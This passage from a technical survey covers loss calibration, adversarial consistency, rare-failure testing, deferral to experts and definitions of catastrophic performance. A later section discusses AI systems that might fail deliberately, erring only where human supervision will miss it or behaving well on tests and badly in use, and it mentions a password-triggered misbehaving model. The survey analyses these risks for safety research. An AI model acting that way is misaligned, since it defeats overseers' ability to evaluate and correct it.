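3. If the best t is below φ(0), the truncated loss has the same negative slope at margin zero as φ. It is therefore calibrated, and its minimiser makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier.
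4. If no t below φ(0) does better than φ(0), a score of zero everywhere is optimal, and it gives no decision at all.

For the hinge loss, the fourth case arises when q is below twice the lowest possible error rate. In the monitoring example, that threshold is 0.0002. Training that targets the worst cases then produces either the never-alarm rule or no rule.

In a limited class, the criterion can change the decisions. The next table compares three classifiers on ten cases.

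| Classifier | Margins | Errors | Average hinge loss | Hinge loss, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | nine at 1, one at −2 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| D | eight at 0.8, two at −0.1 | 2 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| E | ten at 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Minimising the average loss selects C, while minimising the average over the worst 20% of cases (CVaR) selects E, which makes no errors. But if the function class contains only C and D, CVaR selects D, which makes twice as many errors as C. CVaR penalises a single large mistake more than several small ones, and whether this helps depends on which functions the class contains.

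Targeting the worst cases instead of the average loses its effect in a large network that fits every training case, because even the worst training losses are almost zero. Class weights also lose their effect in such a network.

### Groups and structured shifts

CVaR tracks the error rate because the adversary can put extra weight on any case, including individual mistakes. If the adversary can change only the shares of groups fixed in advance, the distributionally robust risk is instead the highest error rate in any group, which the overall error rate does not determine.

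If the two groups are failures and non-failures, never raising an alarm and flagging every input both have a worst-group error rate of 100%. Flagging only the risky inputs has a worst-group error rate of 50%, because it misses half of the failures and raises false alarms on only 0.1% of non-failures. Minimizing worst-group error therefore rules out both useless rules.

Minimizing the worst-group error rate still doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. We reach the lowest worst-group error rate, 33%, by also flagging a third of the low-risk inputs. That catches 17 more failures but adds about 333,000 false alarms, which is far too many if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Someone must also define the groups before training, and a new kind of failure that makes up a small part of a recorded group gets no separate protection.

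### When a small change to the input can cause an error

In adversarial classification, the attacker changes the inputs instead of their weights. For example, a small sticker on a traffic sign might make a neural network misread it. The attacker knows the classifier and the true label, and can move each input by up to a distance ε. The *adversarial 0-1 loss* of a case is 1 if the classifier misclassifies some point within ε of the input, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all cases is the adversarial error rate.

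Adversarial training replaces the 0-1 loss with a surrogate φ and takes the surrogate's largest value over all inputs within distance ε of the original. If φ never increases with the margin, that value is φ at the smallest margin the attacker can produce. The question is whether minimising this quantity also minimises the adversarial error rate.

Minimizing the adversarial surrogate risk with a convex φ may not minimize the adversarial classification error. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) shows this with an example adapted from earlier work. The inputs are spread evenly over a ball so small that the attacker can move any point in it to any other, and η is 1/2 throughout. The example compares two scoring functions.

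- **A constant score of zero**, which counts as a negative decision. The attacker cannot change it, so the adversarial error rate is 1/2, the lowest possible. The surrogate risk is φ(0), which is also the lowest possible.
- **A score of +1/n at the centre and −1/n elsewhere.** The attacker can move each positive case to a point with a negative score and each negative case to the centre. The adversarial error rate is 1. The surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows.

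For the hinge loss with n = 100, the surrogate risk is 1.01, only 1% above its minimum, yet the attacker can make every decision wrong. The same happens with any scores that alternate between +1/n and −1/n within the attacker's reach.

Ordinary calibration does not prevent this because it sets no requirement for inputs with η = 1/2. Either decision is still acceptable there under attack, but neighbouring inputs must get the same one. A convex loss pulls their scores towards zero, where tiny differences in score can change the decision while barely changing the loss.

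### Calibration without consistency

The theory began with linear models. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) consider scores w·x with weights of length 1. Moving an input by ε can lower the margin by at most ε, so the attack succeeds exactly when the margin is ε or less. A good surrogate must therefore keep scores away from zero, but where η is close to 1/2, convex losses favour scores near zero. Bao and colleagues prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated for this target.

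They propose non-convex losses instead, such as a shifted ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat stretches. In an example with attacks of size up to 0.1, 10.4% of cases were vulnerable after training with a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% with the ramp loss. The hinge classifier made fewer errors on unattacked inputs, however.

Calibration does not imply consistency, though the original paper also claimed that it does, as Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) show in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. In one of their examples, inputs lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the attacker can move them by 0.71. Labels follow a simple rule except in one quarter of the circle, where 25% are positive and the rest negative. The best linear classifier points at 45 degrees and has an adversarial error rate of 50%. Minimising the hinge, logistic,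 ramp or sigmoid loss gives a direction of about 8 degrees and an error rate of about 52.6%, even though the ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated here.

Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum, which also replaces an incorrect definition of calibration. Their main results on calibration survived.

Awasthi and colleagues state in their abstract that no continuous surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting without assumptions about the population, but they prove this only for linear models. With unrestricted functions, some continuous surrogates are consistent.

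Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) studied the unrestricted case in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*. They showed that a surrogate can be calibrated only if zero is not among its best scores at η = 1/2. This excludes every convex loss and also the ordinary sigmoid loss, for which all scores are equally good at η = 1/2. Shifting the sigmoid to the right, so that it penalises small positive margins more heavily, makes it calibrated. They conjectured that such shifted losses are also consistent.

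They also criticise earlier work for counting a score of zero as wrong for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker. At a single input with η = 1/2, a score of zero minimises the loss but counts as an error rate of 1, when 1/2 is possible. The criticism is fair, but it does not affect the alternating example, where none of the scores is zero.

### The exact condition

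Frank and Niles-Weed settle the unrestricted case. They assume that φ is continuous and non-negative, never increases, and tends to zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every population exactly when

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0) for some score s.

At η = 1/2, some nonzero score must have a strictly lower expected loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is at least φ(0).

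The ρ-margin loss, a ramp that is 1 for negative margins and falls to zero at margin ρ, does satisfy the condition. At s = ρ the left-hand side is 1/2, while φ(0) is 1. The shifted sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(m−τ)), where m is the margin. It satisfies the condition for every shift τ above zero, which confirms the conjecture for this loss.

The proof that the condition is sufficient treats the attack as a change of population.

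1. The lowest adversarial error rate equals the highest Bayes error rate that the attacker can create by moving each case by at most ε. The same holds for the surrogate risk. Adversarial risk is thus a distributionally robust risk in which cases move instead of changing weight.
2. If a sequence of functions minimises the adversarial surrogate risk, it also minimises the ordinary surrogate risk on the population after the best attack.
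3. Under the condition, all scores in some band around zero cost at least a fixed amount more than the best score, whatever η is. The functions in the sequence must therefore leave this band on almost all of the attacked population.
4. With scores outside the band, a wrong sign within the attacker's reach makes a clear difference to the surrogate loss. Tiny alternating scores can no longer hide it, so the adversarial error rate approaches its minimum too.

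### When convex losses still work

The alternating example needs a population in which the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable. In other populations, convex losses can remain consistent. Meunier and colleagues prove that every surrogate calibrated in the ordinary sense is adversarially consistent when some function has an adversarial error rate of zero, for example when the classes are more than 2ε apart.

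*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes a more general result. For populations with a density, convex calibrated losses are consistent exactly when the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. Essentially unique means that if two classifiers are both best, so is any classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. In the alternating example, "always positive" and "always negative" are both best, but a mixture of the two has an adversarial error rate of 1. Equivalently, the losses are consistent exactly when some best attack leaves no share of the population with η exactly 1/2.

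When two classes are equally common and normally distributed with equal spread, the best attack moves each class towards the other by ε. If ε is less than half the distance between the means, the classes remain distinct and convex losses are consistent. If ε is half the distance or more, the attacker can make the classes coincide, and convex losses are no longer consistent.

Low noise in the original data is therefore not enough. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive cases, all at 0.5, and negative cases, all at −0.5. Every label is certain, but with ε = 0.6 the attacker can move both classes to zero, where η becomes 1/2. Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can be calibrated for linear models if η stays a fixed distance from 1/2, but calibration does not guarantee consistency.

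If only 0.01% of the cases in this example are positive, η at zero is 0.0001 after the attack, and the problem with convex losses disappears. But the adversarial 0-1 loss, like the ordinary one, weights a miss and a false alarm equally, so the best classifier under attack never raises an alarm, even though a cut-off at zero catches every failure when there is no attack.

### How much adversarial error can remain

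For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the excess adversarial error rate is at most the excess adversarial surrogate risk. The bound holds because the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss and both losses have the same lowest adversarial risk.

Frank extends such bounds to other losses. Let η* be the probability of a positive label after the best attack on the surrogate risk, and suppose it is always at least α away from 1/2. The excess adversarial error rate is then at most

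(3 + √5)/2 ÷ [φ(0) − H(½ − α)]

times the excess adversarial surrogate risk, where H(η) is the lowest expected surrogate loss at η. For an adversarially consistent loss, α can be zero, so the bound holds for every population. The table gives the resulting factors and includes a separate bound of Frank's for populations where no attack need succeed.

| Loss | Population | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | any | 1 |
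| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | any | 11.3 |
| Hinge or logistic (base 2) | lowest adversarial error rate is zero | 1 |
| Hinge | η* at least 1/4 from 1/2 | 5.2 |
| Logistic (base 2) | η* at least 1/4 from 1/2 | 13.9 |

As η* approaches 1/2, the factors for convex losses grow without limit. Frank also gives a bound for populations where η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2, as with the two normal distributions, but it is very loose. With means of −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 0.9, the bound for the hinge loss falls below 1 only when the excess surrogate risk is below about 0.00015. Frank leaves open whether the bounds can be improved and attributes one of their constants to the method of proof.

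Zhong shows that, for limited hypothesis classes that meet mild assumptions, adversarial training with convex losses or the sigmoid loss has no useful H-consistency bound that holds for every population. The ρ-margin loss does have such bounds, although they include minimisability gaps.

### What a non-convex loss costs

The losses that satisfy the exact condition are harder to minimise. The shifted sigmoid, like the ordinary sigmoid, is almost flat at very negative margins. The ρ-margin loss is flat at all negative margins, so a case that is misclassified under every change the attacker can make contributes no gradient.

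A limited class of classifiers can cause failures here too. In another simulation by Awasthi and colleagues, some linear classifier had an adversarial error rate of zero, but minimising the hinge, logistic, sigmoid or one version of the ramp loss gave rates of 7% to 8%. Minimising a ρ-margin loss gave a rate of zero, because the class contained a function with zero surrogate risk. The right value of ρ depends on how large the margins in the class can be.

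These results do not show which loss works best in practice. Zhong reports that smooth adversarial versions of cross-entropy and related losses gave higher accuracy than TRADES, an established adversarial training method, both with and without attacks.

Like the hinge loss, these non-convex losses lose information about probabilities. The best score for the ρ-margin loss has magnitude at least ρ at every η, and for the shifted sigmoid it is always infinite. Moving the cut-off therefore cannot produce a cost-sensitive threshold. The consistency theorems above cover only equal costs.

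## What does a low error rate say about catastrophic failures?

Conditional value at risk and adversarial training change which losses are averaged, but both still produce an average. When one failure would do irreversible harm, a user needs to know the chance of at least one failure over the whole period of use. That chance is small only if the error rate is far below one divided by the number of uses, and ordinary testing can rarely confirm rates that low. Any conclusion from tests also depends on later use resembling the test conditions.

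### Tests that find no failure

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and we test it on n independent cases from the population it will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If n tests produce no failure, we can reject every failure rate above 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand tests without a failure rule out rates above 0.0003, but a system that fails once in 100,000 cases would pass them all 90% of the time.

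If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a failure rate of one in a million, a million uses have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The table assumes the highest failure rate consistent with tests that found no failures.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of a failure in a million uses at that rate |
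|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 26% |
| 58 million | 5 in 100 million | 5% |

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is low enough to keep the chance of any failure during the planned uses below 5%, we need about 58 tests without a failure for every planned use. We must also run these tests after the system is final. If developers repair a failure and repeat the same tests, passing them no longer supports the bound on the failure rate, because the developers have fitted the system to those cases.

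### Why a vanishing average is too weak

Guarantees for systems that learn during use often promise that the average error per step goes to zero. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe on day t is 1/t, starting from the second day. The average daily risk then goes to zero, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe through day T is

(1/2) × (2/3) × … × ((T − 1)/T) = 1/T.

Suppose a system's risk of catastrophe on day t is 1/t, starting on day 2. After 1,000 days the average daily risk is below 0.7%, but the system had only a 0.1% chance of getting that far without a catastrophe. If the daily risk is 1/t² instead, the risks add up to a finite total, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe still falls towards 1/2. For a catastrophe to be unlikely, the sum of the daily risks has to be small, which is a much stronger requirement than an average that tends to zero.

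*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error. This assumption lets algorithms try every possible behaviour. Without it, an agent may face two unexplored actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and be unable to tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in that situation without extra information, so the paper lets the agent ask a mentor for help.

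### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In their model, an agent takes T steps. At each step it observes a state, described by D numbers, and may ask the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these probabilities over all steps. The agent should do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

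The result needs several assumptions.

- Copying the mentor's action from one state in another lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, such as one with a finite VC dimension. In that case the states must also not concentrate too heavily in small regions.
- The agent can measure distances between states exactly.

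An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action at each step. The agent follows the proposal if it has a record of the mentor taking that action in a state within distance r of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks on a small random share of the remaining steps so that the algorithm keeps learning.

Each mistake therefore happens close to a state where the same action was the mentor's choice, and it adds at most L·r to the risk. If the ordinary algorithm makes M mistakes, the total added risk is at most L·r·M. Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−1/(D+1)) and choose the amount of random asking so that M grows like T^(1/(2D+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. The total added risk then shrinks like

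T^(−1/(2D+2)).

The share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks at the same rate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing both tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps when D = 1 and 10²² times when D = 10. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large D and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Knowing exact distances amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

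They also prove that the same algorithm earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with an average shortfall per step that goes to zero even when some states are impossible to leave. But both results only compare the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the guarantee allows the agent at least the same chance.

### Deferring to an expert

Another way to use help is to train a router that sends each case to one of several fixed experts, which may be people or models. The *deferral loss* is a penalty that depends on the expert picked, for example 1 if that expert is wrong, plus a fee for the expert's time. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one expert is the best choice for most inputs. Routers then tend to send too few cases to specialists, much as ordinary classifiers predict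 rare classes too rarely. This imbalance among experts can arise even when all the classes are equally common.

Their method, MILD, treats the choice of expert as a cost-sensitive classification problem and gives each expert its own margin. They report improvements over an earlier method on four image data sets and on a task of assigning exam questions to language models. There, MILD saved computation by using small models when they were good enough.

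The learning guarantee bounds the average cost, with costs scaled so that none exceeds 1. With a million cases and 95% confidence, the bound includes 0.0012 to allow for an unrepresentative sample. If a catastrophe has cost 1, one catastrophe per 1,000 cases adds only 0.001 to the average, so the bound cannot rule out that rate, whatever its other terms are.

The expert's fee also affects how many failures the best router allows. Suppose a failure costs 1 and a perfect expert charges 0.01. The best router keeps every case with a 0.5% chance of failure, because the expected cost of 0.005 is less than the fee. Among 1,000 such independent cases, the chance of at least one failure is 99%. Keeping them is the right decision if a failure really costs only 100 times the fee. For irreversible harm, the user has to set a far higher cost, which makes the scaled bound even less informative about the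 fees.

### If a system can choose where it fails

The failures discussed so far have not been deliberate, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also considers systems that might fail on purpose. Its alignment team hopes to prove that certain training methods, given enough data and computation, make a system honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. The team sees a problem with such guarantees, because standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data distribution, whereas a sufficiently advanced system could control which cases they occur in. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, part of its list of open research problems, describes a system that misbehaves only in the rare cases where human supervision will predictably miss it.

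The theorems on error rates assume that cases are drawn at random, but they don't assume that failures fall at random among those cases. If R(f) is at most ε, that bound holds wherever f makes its errors, even if an adversary chose them. The theorems therefore still hold for a strategic system, but its behavior undermines the inference from them to a claim about safety.

The inference from a low error rate to low harm is the easiest step to undermine. If errors are unrelated to how much harm they would do, the expected harm is the error rate ε times the average harm per error. If a system errs only on the cases where errors do the most harm, the expected harm can rise to ε times the average over the worst share ε of cases, which is the conditional value at risk of the harm. For Pareto-distributed harm with tail index 1.5, the worst 0.1% of cases account for 10% of the harm expected from erring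 on every case, so errors concentrated there do 100 times as much harm as the same number of random errors. With a tail index of 1.1, they do about 530 times as much.

A system that can tell tests from real use can pass every test and fail afterwards. This violates the assumption that test cases and real cases come from the same distribution. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most wε, where ε is the error rate in testing. If an input appears only in real use, no such w exists, and passing every test doesn't limit how often the system fails on that input.

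Errors can also coincide. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single answer decides a high-stakes question. If three answers are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time when the errors are independent, but 1% of the time when all three are wrong on the same cases. However, if the failure probability is at most ε at each of N uses, the expected number of failures is at most Nε, even when the failures are coordinated.

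UK AISI presents strategic failure as the worst case and does not claim to have found it in existing systems. Its *Learning Theory* lists several open problems that follow from this worst case, including how to keep the error rate at ε after deployment and how to restrict what a system can do in the cases where it still fails. Solving the second problem would help even if a system chose when to fail. If the error rate is ε and no single failure can do more harm than C, the expected harm per use is at most εC.

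### Low training error and high regret

Failures can also concentrate without anyone intending it, because optimisation favours actions that exploit errors in the objective. Developers often train a reward model to predict how good an action is, then train a policy to maximise the predicted reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and co-authors, 2025) warns in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Its measure of regret, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), is the shortfall from the best policy divided by the gap between the best and worst policies.

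A small example shows how a low error and a high regret can occur together.

| Action | Share of training data | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's average error is only 0.001. But a policy that maximises the predicted reward always chooses C, so its normalised regret is 1, the highest possible. The training error is low on average over a population in which C is rare, and that population no longer applies once the policy always chooses C. More data from the original population would make the estimate of the average error more precise, but wouldn't stop the policy from choosing C.

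Better coverage helps. If every action makes up at least a share q of the data, the regret before normalisation is at most the average error divided by q. With q = 0.001, the average error must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. This bound applies to a single choice. When actions are taken in long sequences, many possible sequences will not appear in the data at all.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

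If random tests are unlikely to produce a failure, a developer can try to estimate its probability in other ways. Wu and Hilton call this *low-probability estimation* in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They study small language models that always output the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness comes from the input, which follows a formally defined distribution.

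One approach is importance sampling, in which we search for inputs that produce the rare output, sample them more often, and use weights to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million and causes a failure half the time, so the failure rate is 5 in 10 million. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly contain no failures. If we put the trigger in half of the 10,000 inputs, about 2,500 fail. We give each failure a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, and divide the total by 10,000. This again gives 5 in 10 million, with a typical error of about 2%. But if the search misses another trigger, the estimate will usually be too low, and we won't be able to tell from the data.

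The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations (its internal numbers) on ordinary inputs. The QLD method splits each input's activation vector into a part that makes the rare token more likely and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. Ten thousand inputs yield 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no real input did.

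Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling performed better than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. They tested small models and single-token outputs, so this ranking may not hold for a harmful plan carried out over many steps.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At the lower end, a clean-test bound would need about three billion tests. The paper also identifies a source of bias in QLD. The method makes the two parts uncorrelated but treats them as independent, and uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, let u be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and v = u². These are uncorrelated, but u = 0 never occurs with v = 1. Recombining them at random would give that impossible pair a probability of 2/9.

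Any such estimate depends on the chosen distribution of inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret 20-character password. The probability of failure on random text is practically zero, and a correct estimate would show this, but the probability is 1 when someone who knows the password enters it. Wu and Hilton have this kind of shift in inputs in mind when they argue that rare outputs matter for worst-case behaviour.

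Wu and Hilton also propose training a model to minimise the estimated probability of a bad output. Adversarial training needs an input that causes the failure, while an estimate can give a training signal before anyone finds one. However, the estimate then becomes a surrogate for the real probability, and training could lower the estimate without lowering the real probability. Wu and Hilton conclude that stronger guarantees require new estimation methods, and UK AISI still lists finding them as an open problem.

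### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) examines how risk grows with the number of queries. It uses the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. These probabilities can be more informative than a count of failures, because a query with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer is more worrying than one with a one-in-a-trillion chance, even if both get harmless answers in the test.

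The forecast extrapolates the largest elicitation probabilities with extreme-value distributions, which describe the maximum of a large sample. For example, suppose the largest probability is one in a million among 1,000 queries and one in 100,000 among 10,000 queries. If it keeps growing tenfold whenever the number of queries does, it reaches 1% among ten million queries, so a developer would expect failures at a scale that the test never reached.

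The forecast depends on the tail keeping its shape and on future queries resembling the test queries. Jones and co-authors suggest building the test set from past use or a small trial release. They leave it to later work to check how well each extreme-value distribution fits, model whether the test queries capture the tail, and estimate the uncertainty of the forecasts. Without uncertainty estimates, a user cannot tell whether a forecast of 1% is compatible with a true value of 0.01%.

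They also propose tracking the largest elicitation probability during deployment, which would show whether the model is getting close to the unwanted behaviour and let them update the forecast. Such monitoring relies less on the first test set, but it would still miss a behaviour whose probability jumps from almost zero to almost one on a new kind of query, as with the password.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

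Regret measures the distance from the best possible result, so it cannot separate a modest success from a disaster. Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a random course of events that has the simplest possible description and is independent of what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree κ, a number between 0 and 1, if

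V ≤ κ × orthogonal value + (1 − κ) × baseline value.

A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so its κ is tiny. At κ = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary state of the world. Even worse outcomes are possible, but only an agent that deliberately seeks what people hate would reach the worst one.

Marklund and colleagues work this out for a 48 by 48 grid with one attractive and one repellent cell, both placed at random. Human activity has already moved the state towards the attractive cell and continues to do so. They prove that the orthogonal value is zero, because a path chosen without regard to the two cells is equally likely to pass near either, and that the baseline value is higher. With their settings the baseline is about 7.8, so performance of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 1/2. For the game Minecraft, they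 argue informally that worlds drawn from any very simple distribution would lack the cities that players had built.

The definition can miss rare failures because V is an expected value calculated before deployment. Suppose an agent in the grid usually raises the value from 7.8 to 8.6 but has a 5% chance of reducing it to zero. Its expected value is about 8.2, which is above the baseline, so the definition does not count its performance as harmful. It would do so only if the chance of losing everything exceeded about 9%. Limiting that chance takes a separate requirement.

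Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, compare misaligned goals to the gap between the hinge loss and the 0-1 loss, and add that the choice of data can also create a gap. One driving model may imitate people better than another on wide, empty roads but worse in rare emergencies, and still have a lower average loss. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, therefore uses separate requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of cases and acceptable limit. The aim is to minimise the share of requirements that the model violates, so better performance on empty roads cannot make up for a failure in emergencies.

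One of their theorems resembles the 3/n rule. We draw 600 requirements at random and test the model on 35 fresh cases for each. If it stays within the limit in all 600 tests, we can certify with 95% confidence that it exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of requirements. If we knew exactly how the model performs on each requirement, 300 requirements would be enough. We need twice as many because 35 cases are only guaranteed to reveal a violation of that size with probability at least one half.

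A second theorem, about training, assumes that some model meets almost every requirement by a margin, and that a learning procedure can find a good enough model for any weighting of the requirements. Under these assumptions, repeatedly training models, with more weight on the requirements that earlier ones violated, produces a random mixture of models that meets all the training requirements on average. For 100 requirements, a net margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires training about 24,000 models, one per round.

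Neither theorem shows that meeting the training requirements leads to meeting new ones, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this the main open question. The certificate also allows violations of 1% of requirements, however much harm those violations could do. Test cases for a requirement about emergencies can come from emergencies alone, so there is no need to wait for them to occur in ordinary driving, but someone has to think of the emergency first.
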